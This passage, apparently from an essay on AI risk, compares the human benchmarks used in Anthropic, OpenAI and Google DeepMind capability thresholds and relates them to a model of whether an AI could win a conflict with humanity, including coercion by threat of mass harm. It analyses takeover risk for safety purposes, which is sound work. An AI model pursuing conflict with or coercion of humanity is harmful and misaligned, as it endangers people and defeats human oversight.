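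When the available tests become too easy for AI, evaluators lose their best evidence of how capable it is, just as the success factor may be starting to rise. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update likewise describes capabilities that are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. People should therefore date any estimate that is low because the AI is weak, and redo it for each new model.

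### What company thresholds compare AI with

AI companies publish frameworks listing the abilities that would make them add safeguards or stop. Most of these thresholds include a comparison with people, though it is often easy to miss.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. This threshold compares the AI with a single junior researcher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company has since changed it. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post about that report, quotes the definition now in use as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". The comparison is now with a whole research organization at its pace before AI assistance.

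A pace of progress is easier to connect with real consequences than a job title, but it is hard to measure. METR's central estimate puts Anthropic's overall progress at about double the historical rate, while Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI, just under double. Whether the company has reached the threshold could depend on how much of the speedup one credits to AI rather than to extra staff and chips.

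OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a superhuman scientist has to outperform one colleague or the whole department. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is clearer, since one of its thresholds is AI that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers who improve AI, at a similar cost.

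Thresholds for weapons concern the people an AI helps rather than the people it outperforms. OpenAI's "High" level for biology compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has only the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a lower threshold for helping people with basic technical training and a higher one for substantially helping a moderately well-funded state program, which would already have expert teams.

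| Threshold | Comparison in it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research, 2025 | An entry-level remote researcher | Single person |
| Anthropic, AI research, 2026 | The pace of progress before AI assistance | Research organization |
| OpenAI, AI research, "High", 2025 | A mid-career engineer for every researcher | Single people, in many copies |
| OpenAI, AI research, "Critical", 2025 | A research scientist, or five times the company's pace in 2024 | Single person or research organization |
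| Google DeepMind, AI research, 2025 | Any team of the company's AI researchers | Expert team |
| OpenAI, biology, "High", 2025 | A novice with the tools of 2021 | Single person whom the AI helps |
| Anthropic, weapons, higher threshold, 2025 | A moderately well-funded state program | Expert team that the AI helps |

None of these thresholds compares AI with civilization. That is sensible for a warning system, since a company that waited until its model could beat everyone would act too late. But it means that a model crossing a company's threshold gives us little direct evidence about whether it could win a conflict with humanity.

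Crossing a threshold for AI research affects P(L), because faster research makes the higher levels more likely within any given period. Crossing a weapons threshold affects the chance of success, mostly for coercion by threat of mass harm. If a model crossed Google DeepMind's threshold tomorrow, it would be reasonable to move some probability from the row for single people to the rows below it, but the 90% success rate would still apply only to the last row.
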